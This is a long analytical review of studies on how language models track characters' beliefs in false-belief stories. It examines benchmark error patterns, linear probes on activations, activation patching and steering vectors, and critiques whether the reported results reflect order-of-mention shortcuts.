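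GPT-4's most common error was to reply that it did not have enough information, although the prompt specified that every question had an answer. When DeepSeek-R1 finished but answered incorrectly, it usually named the first room where the two characters had been together, which Getachew and Saparov call the "first common location" error. GPT-4 also made this error, at about the same rate at every distance, but it named other rooms more often than DeepSeek-R1 did.

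This error is different from the first-mention rule. Other characters have entered other rooms before Bob and Anne meet, so the model has to find their meeting in the text. It then seems to stop at Bob's first sight of Anne and miss the later move that he also saw. The model may also be confusing Bob's location with Anne's. The storyboard keeps Bob in the room where he met Anne, so this confusion would give the same answer unless they had already met somewhere else by chance.

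The ten-sentence story that the researchers use to illustrate the error could not reveal it, because Bob and Anne's first common location is also the correct answer. They first cross paths in room 2. Later they are both in room 3, and Bob sees Anne go back to room 2 before she leaves for room 1.

Their classification also divides errors only into missing answers, answers that name the first common location, and everything else. The last category combines answers that name Anne's actual room, which a recency rule or a reality default would produce, with all the other wrong rooms. This hardly matters for DeepSeek-R1, because few of its finished answers fell into that category, but it could hide some preference for Anne's actual room in GPT-4.

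StorySim also varies distance without varying whether Bob sees Anne's last move. In this storyboard he always misses that move and no other, so a model could answer every story correctly, at every distance, by naming the room Anne was in before it. On Sally–Anne, the same rule gives the starting location. The models' errors show that they did not apply the rule consistently, but it could account for some of their correct answers. The program could easily generate the missing comparisons, such as stories in which Bob also sees the last move or misses two moves in a row.

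### Recalling a belief that has since changed

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) also describes a recency effect in conversations where a character's belief changes. Its test, DToM-Track, uses two-character conversations written by a language model, with a change of mind planned for a particular turn. In one, Alex wants to book a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes he can do so on the day. At turn 4 the manager tells him that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The questions ask what Alex believed before the change, what he believes after it, and when his belief changed.

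The full set has 5,794 questions, including others about false beliefs and second-order beliefs. Each has four options, so guessing would give 25%. These are the accuracies of the six models, in per cent:

| Model | Belief before the change | Belief after the change | When it changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 15.6 | 55.0 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12.1 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
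| Ministral, 14 billion | 30.0 | 64.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.6 | 68.5 | 75.0 |
| Mistral Large | 40.0 | 65.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 40.9 | 71.3 | 76.1 |
| Average | 27.7 | 63.9 | 67.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that recent beliefs crowd out earlier ones. The best support comes from the two smallest models, which scored 12.1% and 15.6% on questions about the earlier belief. These scores are well below chance, so the models must have been systematically choosing a wrong option, probably the updated belief. The researchers also attribute the problem to how models represent time, not to their scale, but the two largest models answered more than twice as many of these questions correctly as the two smallest.

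Losing an earlier belief is a different failure from ignoring what a character saw. Suppose Mira comes back from the garden, looks in the drawer, and then finds her key in the jar. A model that passes all eight versions of her original story could still answer "jar" when asked where she thought the key was before she looked, because it replaced her old belief when she learned the truth. Another model might assume that characters know about every event as soon as it happens. It would fail the original false-belief story but could still correctly answer the question about Alex, who did learn about the policy at turn 4.

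The high accuracy after the change is also weak evidence of belief tracking. Alex's new belief is both true and the most recently mentioned, so the last-mention rule, the reality default and his actual belief all lead to the same option. The old belief always comes first. If Alex later said "I had assumed I could book on the day", the old belief would become the more recent mention, which would test whether the models' answers depend on the last mention or on his change of mind.

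The conversations contain phrases such as "Actually" and "I just realized" at the point where a belief changes. These may help models find the right turn, and Nguyen and colleagues plan to test versions without them. They checked the answer key with a language model and have not yet tested people. Only 340 of the questions are about the earlier belief, and if some of these are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked, the 27.7% understates what the models can recall.

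### Reasoning models and newer systems

The larger commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, made no errors on 60 order-controlled items about the two painters. This rules out a strong preference for the last colour, at least in this one kind of story. The true error rate could still be as high as about 5% overall, or about 10% in one of the orders, since each order accounts for only about 30 of the items.

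There is some evidence that spelling out intermediate steps removes order effects. On the second-order question about colours, the base version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters was right 11% of the time after a few worked examples. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 37%, and its answers depended on the order. When Steele and colleagues added a prompt that led the models through two steps, first what Ben believes and then what Anna thinks he believes, the scores rose to 99% and 100%. But the researchers supplied those steps, whereas a reasoning model has to find them itself. DeepSeek-R1's failures on StorySim show that it can lose track of events in a long list while trying to do so.

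In the revised StorySim article, Getachew and Saparov tested the newest systems in these experiments: GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and several sizes of Qwen 3.5. Each model read 100 stories of 100 events and answered a second-order question, such as where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is, and a factual question about where Alice went when all three were in the same room. The two questions have the same answer, but the factual one specifies which event to look for.

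All the models did far worse on the belief question. GPT-5.4 was only 9 percentage points ahead of GPT-4 on it, despite the two years between them. Losing track of the rooms can't explain the whole difference, because the models could often find the same move when the question described it. But the comparison isn't perfectly stable, since GPT-4 did better on the belief question than on the factual one in the 2025 version of the article. GPT-5.4 missed 19 of the factual questions but answered the belief question correctly for 10 of those 19 stories, so the wording of the factual question may have caused some of its errors.

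This experiment can't measure an order gap for the newer models, because all the stories have the same sequence of key events and a mislead distance of 30. It shows that the belief question is hard for these models, but not whether their answers favour the first meeting, the last move or neither. The choice of distance may also affect the results, since in the 2025 experiments on second-order questions, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 both improved sharply at distances of 30 and 40 and got worse again at 50.

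## What probes decode from a model's activations

A model may compute what Mira believes but still answer wrongly because it loses that information before producing its answer. To check, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as a character's belief from the model's activations. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each token of a text before it predicts the next one.

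Probes can use the same shortcuts as models. If the order in which the locations are mentioned predicts the protagonist's belief in the stories used to train a probe, the probe can score highly by decoding that order.

### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. Probing a model for Mira's belief takes five steps:

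1. Collect many stories like hers and add a statement to each, such as "The key is in the drawer."
2. Label each text twice, once for whether the protagonist believes the statement and once for whether it is true.
3. Run the model on each text and record its activations at the final token, one layer at a time.
4. Fit a classifier for one of the labels on most of the texts.
5. Measure its accuracy on the texts left out.

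The classifier is usually a logistic regression, which gives the probability that the label is "yes":

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The term w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Fitting changes only w and b, not the language model. The last step is essential because a classifier with thousands of weights can fit its training texts by coincidence.

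### A probe that reads order instead of belief

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell whether Mira believes the key is in the drawer or the jar, but the last location word is "drawer" in all the false-belief stories and "jar" in all the true-belief ones. A probe that reads only that word scores 100%, including on new stories with the same wording.

In a toy example where the activations contain both kinds of information, each activation list has just two numbers. The first is +1 if Mira believes the key is in the drawer and −1 if she believes it is in the jar. The second is +2 if the last location word is "drawer" and −2 if it is "jar". In the training stories, Mira's belief always matches the last location word, so the only lists are (1, 2) and (−1, −2).

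Fitting normally includes a penalty on large weights, which here makes the weights proportional to the strength of the two signals. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 1.2, with b = 0. For a new story in which Mira believes "drawer" and the last word is "drawer", the weighted sum is 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0, and the probe gives "drawer" a probability of 95%. If Mira believes "drawer" but the last word is "jar", the sum is 0.6 − 2.4 = −1.8, and the probability falls to 14%, so the probe outputs "jar". It gets every such story wrong, although the first number still matches Mira's belief in all of them.

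If the researcher instead trains the probe on stories in which order and belief vary independently, the second number no longer helps predict the label. Its fitted weight is zero, and the probe scores 100% in both orders. So the first probe's fall to 0% on reversed stories shows that it relied on order, but doesn't show that the activations lack information about belief. The table gives the expected scores for a probe that uses only the last location and one that uses only Mira's belief.

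| Test | Uses the last location | Uses Mira's belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New stories with the same link between order and belief | 100% | 100% |
| New stories with the link reversed | 0% | 100% |
| Order crossed with belief in training and test | 50% | 100% |
| Labels shuffled at random in training and test | 50% | 50% |

A shuffled-label control can't show whether a probe decodes belief or order of mention, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both. If a probe trained on shuffled labels still beat 50% on new texts, the test would be faulty, for instance because information about the test labels had leaked into training.

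In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, which measure how much a probe can memorise. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and keeps it the same in every text, so that "drawer" might always count as 1 and "jar" as 0. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. If it does about as well on them as on beliefs, its success with beliefs is weak evidence about the model. Control tasks don't test whether the probe relies on the order of mention.

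Two other comparisons test whether the model contributes anything beyond the wording. In a word-only baseline, the researcher fits the classifier to features of the text, such as its last location word, instead of activations. The other uses activations from an untrained model, which has the same structure but random weights. Those activations still depend on the words and their positions, so if a probe does as well on them as on a trained model's activations, its accuracy is no evidence that the trained model learned to track beliefs.

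### Noor's milk and the two labels

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, probed Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used stories from BigToM, a dataset made by having GPT-4 fill in templates. The stories involve many kinds of change, not only changes of location. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk while Noor is busy. The story ends with Noor either seeing the swap or not seeing it.

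The researchers followed each version with one of two statements about what the pitcher contains, which makes four texts:

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Yes | oat milk | no | no |
| No | almond milk | yes | no |
| No | oat milk | no | yes |

Zhu and colleagues call the third column the oracle's belief, meaning that of an observer who knows everything, and the fourth the protagonist's.

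BigToM doesn't cross order of mention with belief. Its template gives the original state first, then the event that changes it, then whether the protagonist noticed. A rule that accepts any statement describing the later state gets the factual label right in all four texts. The same rule gets Noor's belief right when she sees the swap and wrong when she doesn't, so it scores 50% on belief. A rule that accepts the earlier state also scores 50% on belief.

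Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They repeated the training with 100 random splits of the data. These are the average accuracies of the best heads:

| Label | Guessing | Best head | True-belief stories | False-belief stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact | 50% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
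| Protagonist's belief | 50% | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| Both at once | 25% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% |

Many heads outside the first layers predicted the factual label well. Most heads were no better than chance at predicting the protagonist's belief, and the ten best were all in layer 10. On a single split, some heads exceeded 80% accuracy on the belief label, but none averaged above 80% over the 100 splits.

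The 97.8% on the factual label is no evidence that the model represents a state of affairs separately from the order of the story. A probe could get almost the same result by checking whether the statement matches the later state. It may not even need the story. In the examples that Zhu and colleagues print, the event usually makes something worse, as when coral is damaged, flowers wilt, or a projector turns off. A probe could therefore do well by labeling as true whichever statement describes the less welcome state. A baseline that sees only the statements would test this.

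### Why the belief label is harder to get from order

Order cannot explain the 78.3%, because any rule that depends only on order averages 50% on Noor's belief. The word "not" in the story's last sentence cannot explain it alone either, because Noor believes one of the two statements whether or not she sees the swap. The probe has to combine the two cues, since Noor believes the statement about almond milk when she sees the swap and the one about oat milk when she doesn't.

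A linear probe can't compute this combination, because it adds up the evidence from each activation and so can't reverse the meaning of one cue depending on the other. If a head's activations contained only the two cues, separately, a linear probe could get at most three of the four texts right, for an overall accuracy of 75% (100% on one kind of story and 50% on the other). Zhu and colleagues happened to use 75% as the threshold for their significance tests, and their ten best heads exceeded it by only one to three percentage points.

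But the best head was about equally accurate on true-belief and false-belief stories. Averaging over splits where the probe favoured true beliefs and splits where it favoured false ones doesn't explain this. Accuracy would then swing between 50% and 100% from one split to the next, but the confidence interval for true-belief stories runs only from 79.5% to 82.0%. Some heads in Mistral therefore appear to combine what Noor saw with what the statement says.

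This is the most persuasive result in the article, but it doesn't establish that the model represents a belief. BigToM explicitly states whether the protagonist noticed the change, so a model could use "sees" and "does not see" as a shortcut, just as it could use "watches" in Mira's story.

The probe for both labels at once is weaker evidence, although its 79.0% accuracy looks more impressive against a chance level of 25%. Its four classes are the four rows of Noor's table. Telling them apart requires two cues, which milk the statement names and whether Noor saw the swap, and a linear probe with four outputs can use each cue separately. It could therefore score 100% even if the model never combined them. This matters for later experiments because Zhu and colleagues steered the model's answers with a direction taken from this probe.

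They also traced which words in a story most affect the activations along that direction. These included the protagonist's first action, the event that changes the situation and the sentence about what the protagonist noticed. That sentence would have a large effect under either reading, since the probe has to use it to distinguish the four classes.

The same ambiguity affects *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025), which applies the method to models that process images or video, including LLaVA-Next-Video, using scenes set in a simple two-dimensional grid world. Linear probes could decode the protagonist's belief from many attention heads, and a plot of the activations showed four clusters, one for each combination of the two labels. The same clusters would appear if the activations encoded the kind of story and the kind of statement separately.

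Zhu and colleagues also tried probes with a hidden layer of 256 units, and accuracy generally rose. These probes can combine cues themselves, so their higher accuracy does not establish whether the model had already combined the cues or the probe did so.

### The same probes on ToMi

Zhu and colleagues repeated the probing on ToMi, the dataset that shuffles some of its events. In their example, a belt is in a bathtub, Evelyn leaves the cellar, and Owen moves the belt to an envelope. The text then proposes an action, looking for the belt in the bathtub, and the probe classifies whether it fits Evelyn's belief. The results were similar, in that most heads predicted the factual label and a few in the middle layers could separate the protagonist's belief.

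In ToMi, the model has to infer what Evelyn saw from when she left, so a rule about the word "sees" can't explain success there. But the bathtub is mentioned before the envelope, just as the original milk is mentioned before its replacement in the other dataset. Agreement between the two datasets therefore doesn't test whether the probes depend on order.

Heads that did well on BigToM also tended to do well on ToMi, with a correlation of 0.86 between their four-way accuracies, so the useful information is in roughly the same heads. However, Zhu and colleagues fitted new probes for ToMi, and the weights of these probes were only moderately similar to those for BigToM. A stricter test would apply the BigToM probes to ToMi without refitting. Applying them to stories that mention the new location first would test whether they depend on the order of mention.

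### Larger models and stricter controls

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to twelve models, six from the Llama 2 family and six from Pythia, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It also used BigToM with both labels. It probed the residual stream, the running total to which every part of a layer adds its output, rather than individual attention heads.

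Probes could decode the factual label from the first layers onwards. Their accuracy quickly approached 100%, and reached 95% even for the smallest Pythia. They could decode the protagonist's belief only from the middle layers onwards, and accuracy varied by model, reaching about 80% for the base version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and about 60% for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Training Llama 2 for chat raised the best accuracy by 20 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 11 at 13 billion and 5 at 70 billion.

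The gap between the two labels is what one would expect if order of mention, or the statement alone, reveals the factual label but not the belief label. It also fits the researchers' interpretation that models represent the facts more robustly than other people's beliefs. The experiment can't separate these explanations because its stories have the same fixed order as those of Zhu and colleagues.

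Bortoletto and colleagues added two controls. When they shuffled the belief labels, accuracy dropped to chance. They also repeated the probing with the activations reduced to 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. These probes generally kept most of the original accuracy. They conclude that the probes capture structured representations of belief rather than spurious correlations.

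The controls make it unlikely that the probes succeeded only because they had thousands of weights to fit, but they don't support such a broad conclusion. With shuffled labels, accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the probes had relied on a phrase such as "does not see" combined with the order of the two states. Using fewer components makes it harder for a probe to memorise texts, but the directions in which the activations vary most can easily encode a wording cue.

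### Accuracy below chance

In the early layers, probes for the protagonist's belief did worse than random guessing, and in the smallest Pythia model even the best probe was well below 50%. Bortoletto and colleagues found the same problem when they reproduced the work of Zhu and colleagues, whose code replaces every accuracy below 50% with 50%. The published maps of attention heads therefore do not show how far below chance the accuracy for some heads fell.

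Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the low scores to overfitting, which means learning accidental features of the training texts. When they stopped training the probes for one model after fewer than ten steps, accuracy was at chance. But overfitting alone should lower accuracy on new texts only to 50%. To score lower, a probe must learn something that reverses between training and test.

The matched versions of each story could cause such a reversal. Noor believes the statement about almond milk in one version and not in the other. If a random split puts the first version in the training set and the second in the test set, a probe that has memorised "yes" for Noor and almond milk will get the test version wrong. The factual label is "yes" in both versions, so memorising it helps. Such a split would explain why early layers do so badly on belief and why even the 70-million-parameter Pythia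 does so well on the facts.

This explanation is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by keeping all four versions of each story on the same side of the split. If it is right, the reported accuracies are too high for probes that decode the facts and may be too low for probes that decode the protagonist's belief.

### Small changes to the prompt

Bortoletto and colleagues also tested whether small additions to the text affect what a probe can read:

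| Addition | Expected effect | Effect on the belief label in Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten random tokens before the statement | lower | generally lower |
| A second statement, from another story | lower | lower in every model |
| A note that the statement refers to the end of the story | higher | generally lower |
| A sentence giving the protagonist's initial belief | higher | higher |

The probe's accuracy on the factual label hardly changed, and the irrelevant second statement lowered it only to about 95%. Bortoletto and colleagues describe the models' representations of other people's beliefs as brittle.

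The sentence about the initial belief affects order by adding another mention of the original state, as in "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk". But it appears whether or not Noor sees the swap, so a rule based purely on order would still score 50%. The improvement must therefore come from something else. The sentence may help by making it easier to link the original state to Noor, or by supplying a phrase, "Noor believes", that a model can match with the statement when no later sentence mentions her seeing a change.

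The note about time addresses a real ambiguity, but it did not help. The statement that the pitcher contains oat milk is true at the beginning of Noor's story and false at the end, and a model may represent both facts. The article's explanation of this change also gets its example backwards by saying that Noor will believe the pitcher contains almond milk if she misses the swap.

These experiments change the text around the story but keep its two states in the same order. A probe unaffected by all four additions could still fail on a story that mentioned the almond milk first.

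### A perfect probe that need not read a belief

Steele and colleagues use a probe that classifies whether a colour word belongs to a sentence about belief or one about reality, based on the model's activations for that word. They report a perfect score on their texts that state a belief and a fact in random order, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red."

In the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, probes reached a balanced accuracy of 1.000 in every layer from 1 to 28. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies for the two classes, so a probe can't raise it by favouring the more common one. The split was grouped to keep related items together, and accuracy was near chance with shuffled labels.

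Random order rules out sentence position as an explanation. But one sentence begins with "Anna believes" and the other with "In reality", and attention can carry information about those openings forward to the colour word within the first layer. If the probe is reading a trace of the opening words, one would expect a perfect score from layer 1 onwards.

Steele and colleagues conclude only that the part of the activations controlling which colour the model names at the colour word doesn't separate believed colours from real ones, even though information about the difference is present there. Their evidence for this comes from interventions in which they change the activations and observe the effect on the answer.

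A probe can show that a label is recoverable from a model's activations, but not that any later layer uses it, because the probe's weights are not part of the model. A probe could probably also detect whether Mira's name appears in the story, but that would not show that her name affects where the model predicts she will look.

In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a probe on Mistral's best attention head decoded the protagonist's belief correctly in 76.2% of false-belief texts. When asked to choose between two answers about the belief, with its activations unmodified, Mistral was right on 33% of false-belief stories and 95% of true-belief ones. The probe and the question used different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the model mostly chose the answer that matched the facts in false-belief stories, although its activations contained better information about the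 protagonist's belief. The facts were also much easier to decode than the belief, which fits the idea that a stronger signal about the facts determined the answer.

### How often does belief decoding reduce to a location rule?

Zhu and colleagues, Bortoletto and colleagues, and Steele and colleagues do not report how often this happens. Measuring the rate would require training probes on one order of mention and testing them on the reverse, across many models and datasets. Rough limits on the rate can be estimated from the published accuracies, and these limits differ for the two labels.

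A rule based on the order in which a story mentions the states could account for nearly all of a probe's accuracy on the factual label in BigToM. It would fail only in the occasional story whose last words describe the original state. In one such story, a monkey eats all the ripe mangoes on a branch, but the text never explicitly says that none are left.

The simple model of mixed strategies limits how many of the probe's answers about the protagonist's belief could come from order or guessing. Rules about order and random guesses both average 50% on these texts, so an accuracy of 78.3% implies that at least 2 × 0.783 − 1, or about 57%, of the answers depend on something else, and at most 43% come from order or guessing. For the base Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, at about 80% accuracy, the limit is 40%. For the largest Pythia, at about 60%, the limit is 80%, so its probe could mostly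 be guessing or following order.

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the true share for Mistral is much smaller than the limit. A probe that accepted the later state regardless of what the protagonist saw would be right on every true-belief story and wrong on every false-belief one. Any net tendency to do this would produce a difference in accuracy between the two types of story. Averaged over the ten best heads, accuracy was 78.0% on true beliefs and 76.4% on false beliefs, a difference of 1.6 points. The largest difference at any one head was 12.4 points, with scores of 82.9% and 70.5%.

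So a rule that always favours one position explains little of the belief decoding in Mistral, and most of the errors look more like noise. The calculation does not test for a rule that picks a position based on the wording, such as "the later state after *sees*, the earlier state after *does not see*", which could account for every correct answer.

Reversing the order in which the story mentions the two states would test whether a probe relies on position. The end of Noor's story could read, "The pitcher now holds almond milk, because a coworker has poured away Noor's oat milk." If a probe trained on the original stories accepted "almond milk" when Noor hadn't seen the change, it would be selecting by position. If it accepted "oat milk", position would no longer explain its success, though the probe could still be linking "does not see" to the state before the change.

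## What changes when activations are altered

A probe can decode the protagonist's belief from a model's activations even if the model never uses that information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations partway through the computation and check whether the answer changes.

### Copying activations from one story into another

The simplest intervention needs two texts that differ in one word. Steele and colleagues illustrate it with "Anna believes the cup is blue" and the same sentence with "red", each followed by "Anna thinks the cup is". The swap takes four steps:

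1. Run the model on the "red" text, called the donor, and save its activations at one token in one layer.
2. Run the model on the "blue" text as far as the same token and layer.
3. Replace the activations there with the saved ones.
4. Let the model finish, and see which colour it names.

If the answer changes from "blue" to "red", the copied activations contain something that can determine the answer.

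Researchers often copy only part of the activations:

new = W · donor + (I − W) · original

Here W keeps the part that lies in a chosen subspace, meaning a small set of directions, and I − W keeps everything else.

A changed answer still doesn't show what the copied activations represent. Near the end of the computation, the activations at the last token contain the answer, so copying them would change the answer even in a model that always repeats the last colour. Researchers therefore have to choose donor prompts for which copying a word, a position or a belief would each lead to a different answer.

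A swap can also work through a route that the model does not normally use. Suppose a list of activations has two numbers. The first is +1 if Mira believes her key is in the drawer and −1 if she believes it is in the jar, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 in every ordinary story, but later layers would answer "drawer" if it were positive and "jar" if it were negative. (The model's ordinary answers come from somewhere else.)

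Suppose a researcher copies only the sum of the two numbers from the donor and keeps the original difference. The original story, where Mira believes "jar", has the list (−1, 0), with a sum of −1 and a difference of −1. The donor has (1, 0), with a sum of 1. Combining the donor's sum with the original difference gives (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the answer becomes "drawer", even though that number never varies in ordinary stories. A program that searches for the subspace with the largest effect could easily select this one.

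### Order of mention as an address

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used activation swaps to trace how three models answer questions about belief. The models were the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The prompt tells it to answer "unknown" if the story gives that character no way of knowing.

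Nobody in these stories moves an object or changes a container's contents after it is first filled. A character therefore has either a true belief or no belief, and the reality default is right whenever the answer is a drink. The task is still hard for many models. Llama 3 70B scored 95%, but the instruction-trained OLMo 2 13B scored only 52%. When the story added sentences about who could observe whom, their scores fell to 92% and 36%.

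Prakash and colleagues propose that the model gives each character, object and drink an ordering identifier, a pattern in the activations that marks it as the first or second of its kind. At the word "beer", the model stores the identifiers of Bob and the bottle together with the one for the first drink. When the question names Bob and the bottle, the model matches their identifiers with the stored ones and retrieves the first drink's identifier. It then uses that identifier to retrieve the word "beer". They call each retrieval a lookback.

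Their clearest experiment separates the position of a drink from its name. The question in both stories is what Carla believes the cup contains:

| | First drink | Second drink | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original story | beer (Bob's bottle) | coffee (Carla's cup) | coffee |
| Donor story | tea (Carla's cup) | another drink (Bob's bottle) | tea |

The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the donor into the original, one layer at a time, in 80 such pairs. After layer 56 of Llama 3 70B, the answer changed to "tea" in every pair, so by then the activations contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer consistently changed to "beer", which is wrong for Carla and doesn't appear in the donor story. The copied activations evidently represented something like "the first drink", and the model looked up the first drink in the original story.

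So a model can use order of mention in a computation that gives the right answer. A last-mention rule would select the second drink in both stories, and the swap in the middle layers would leave the answer as "coffee". This model selects the first or second drink depending on whom and what the question is about, and uses the drink's position to look it up.

In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues used a donor story with the same characters, containers and drinks as the original, but with its two sentences in reverse order. Replacing the original's activations at the drink words with the donor's made the model name the other drink, most reliably between layers 33 and 38. Replacing them at the characters and containers instead, between layers 20 and 34, had this effect only if the researchers kept the activations at the drink words fixed. Otherwise the model updated both sides of the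 comparison, so they still matched and the answer stayed the same, as the account predicts.

The researchers used only stories that the model had answered correctly and don't give its accuracy for each order, so the experiments explain how the model succeeds but don't measure its order gap. The first character always goes with the first container and the first drink, so "first drink" might really mean "the drink in the first sentence". Stories that mention each location twice, as Mira's does, would make it less clear which mention determines the identifier.

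To study what characters know, Prakash and colleagues added sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." They copied activations from a story where one character could observe the other into one where he could not, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink he would have seen.

| Activations copied from the donor | Layers at which the answer changed |
| --- | --- |
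| The sentences about who can observe whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer tokens | after 31 |
| Both | from 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, swapping the activations in only one of the two places did not work, but swapping both did. The researchers infer that the model is matching information between the two places in these layers, so changing only one breaks the match. They have not established what the model retrieves, but they suspect it is the observed character's ordering identifier.

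A rule that always names the first or last drink can't produce these changes, because it never answers "unknown", but a rule based on the phrase "can observe" could. With three characters and three containers, all three models succeeded when nobody could see anyone else, but none consistently handled the sentences about observation.

Prakash and colleagues also tried some of these swaps on BigToM, the dataset with the story about Noor's milk, which does contain false beliefs. They replaced activations at the last token, between layers 33 and 51, with activations from an unrelated story whose correct answer was the first-mentioned state. The model's answer changed from "almond milk" to "oat milk". They call this preliminary evidence that the model uses the same mechanism, although the subspaces differed considerably from those in the stories about Bob and Carla.

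BigToM always mentions the original state first, so the copied information could be "the first state mentioned" or "the state before the change". Mira's stories could separate these. In the classic true-belief version, the answer is "jar", the end location, which is mentioned after "drawer". The donor would be a true-belief story with two other containers that mentions the end location first. The answer should change to "drawer" if the copied activations encode "first-mentioned", and stay "jar" if they encode "where the object is now".

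### Holding a colour and choosing which one to report

Steele and colleagues looked for the point where a model separates belief from fact, using their texts that state both ("Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red.").

They first searched the activations at the colour word for a small subspace that controls the answer about Anna's belief, which they call the value slot. Copying this subspace from a text with a different colour changes the answer to that colour. They then tested the subspace fitted to belief questions on reality questions, and one fitted to reality questions on belief questions. The swap was 89–95% as effective as on the questions each subspace was fitted to, though their table gives 87% for OLMo 2 (the average of 89% in one direction and 85% in the other). Randomly chosen subspaces had almost no effect. The result held at five layers of one model and when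 materials replaced the colours.

The slot therefore seems to hold a colour without marking it as believed or real. A model that only repeated the last colour would also need to store it somewhere, so finding the slot is not evidence against a location rule.

A subspace fitted to beliefs stated in the text also controlled answers about beliefs the model had to infer from which painter Carol saw, and a subspace fitted to inferred beliefs also controlled answers about stated ones. In base models, swapping activations in a subspace was 74–97% as effective on the other kind of belief as on the kind it was fitted to. In the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was 47% from stated to inferred beliefs and 89% from inferred to stated.

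The next experiment is harder to explain with a location rule. Steele and colleagues ended the text about Anna's cup with "The cup is", which models usually complete with the real colour, red. They then copied in a small subspace at the last token from a text about someone's belief that a different object is a third colour, such as green. The answer should be green if the subspace carries a colour, and blue, the colour Anna believes the cup is, if it selects belief over reality.

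The answer changed to the believed colour every time and never to the donor's colour. A matching subspace for reality changed answers about Anna's belief to the real colour. The researchers call these subspaces routers, and each had little effect when used in place of the other. The result held for Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2, each tested on 90 items.

The order of the two sentences is random, so a subspace that selected the first colour or the last colour would have produced the believed colour only about half the time. The subspace could still select the colour from the sentence about a belief. In one model, a router fitted to texts with "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it isn't tied to a single word.

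To test whether the model normally uses the routers, Steele and colleagues removed them from ordinary runs, with no donor. This is called ablation. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after:

| Model | Questions about belief | Questions about reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 95.6% → 0% | 100% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

Removing the wrong router or a random subspace of the same size changed little. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model uses the routers in its ordinary computation. The ablation makes general damage an unlikely explanation, but it can't fully rule out that the effect comes through a route the model doesn't ordinarily use. In the toy example, removing the sum from (1, 0) leaves a sum of 0 and a difference of 1, which gives (0.5, −0.5). The negative second number changes the answer to "jar", although the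 model never uses that number in ordinary stories.

Models usually give the real colour when a prompt such as "The cup is" specifies neither belief nor reality. Surprisingly, they almost always gave the believed colour once the reality router was removed. Perhaps this prompt also depends on the reality router, or perhaps removing the router pushes the activations beyond their normal range.

Another check raises a similar concern. Copying the belief subspace into a question already about belief should change nothing, but in Qwen2.5 it disrupted some answers. Steele and colleagues suspect that the donor texts produce activations slightly different from the model's usual ones at that point. The check was uninformative on Mistral, because copying the belief subspace preserved 66.7% of the answers and copying a random subspace preserved 63.3%.

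They also note that their interventions cover only models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a small set of sentence templates. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered accurately enough for the slot analysis in only one of five item samples, while the 14-billion-parameter version did so in all five. They haven't located the part of the model that works out a belief from what a character saw, since their evidence for that step comes from changing the text.

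### Vectors that push answers towards one location

A researcher can also add the same list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations for every story instead of copying activations from a donor. Kouwenhoven and colleagues did this to find out why "thinks" affects answers so strongly. They took matched pairs of passages, one ending with "thinks" and the other with "goes to get", and calculated the difference between their activations at the last token to get a "think" vector. They built the vector from 11 of the 12 scenarios and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each scenario.

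The model was the instruction-trained OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. The vector had the largest effect in layers 10 to 12. The table shows which location the answers moved towards and how this affected accuracy.

| Passage | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False belief, "goes to get" | start, more accurate | end, less accurate |
| False belief, "thinks" | end, less accurate | end, less accurate |
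| True belief, "goes to get" | start, less accurate | end, more accurate |
| True belief, "thinks" | little change | end, more accurate |

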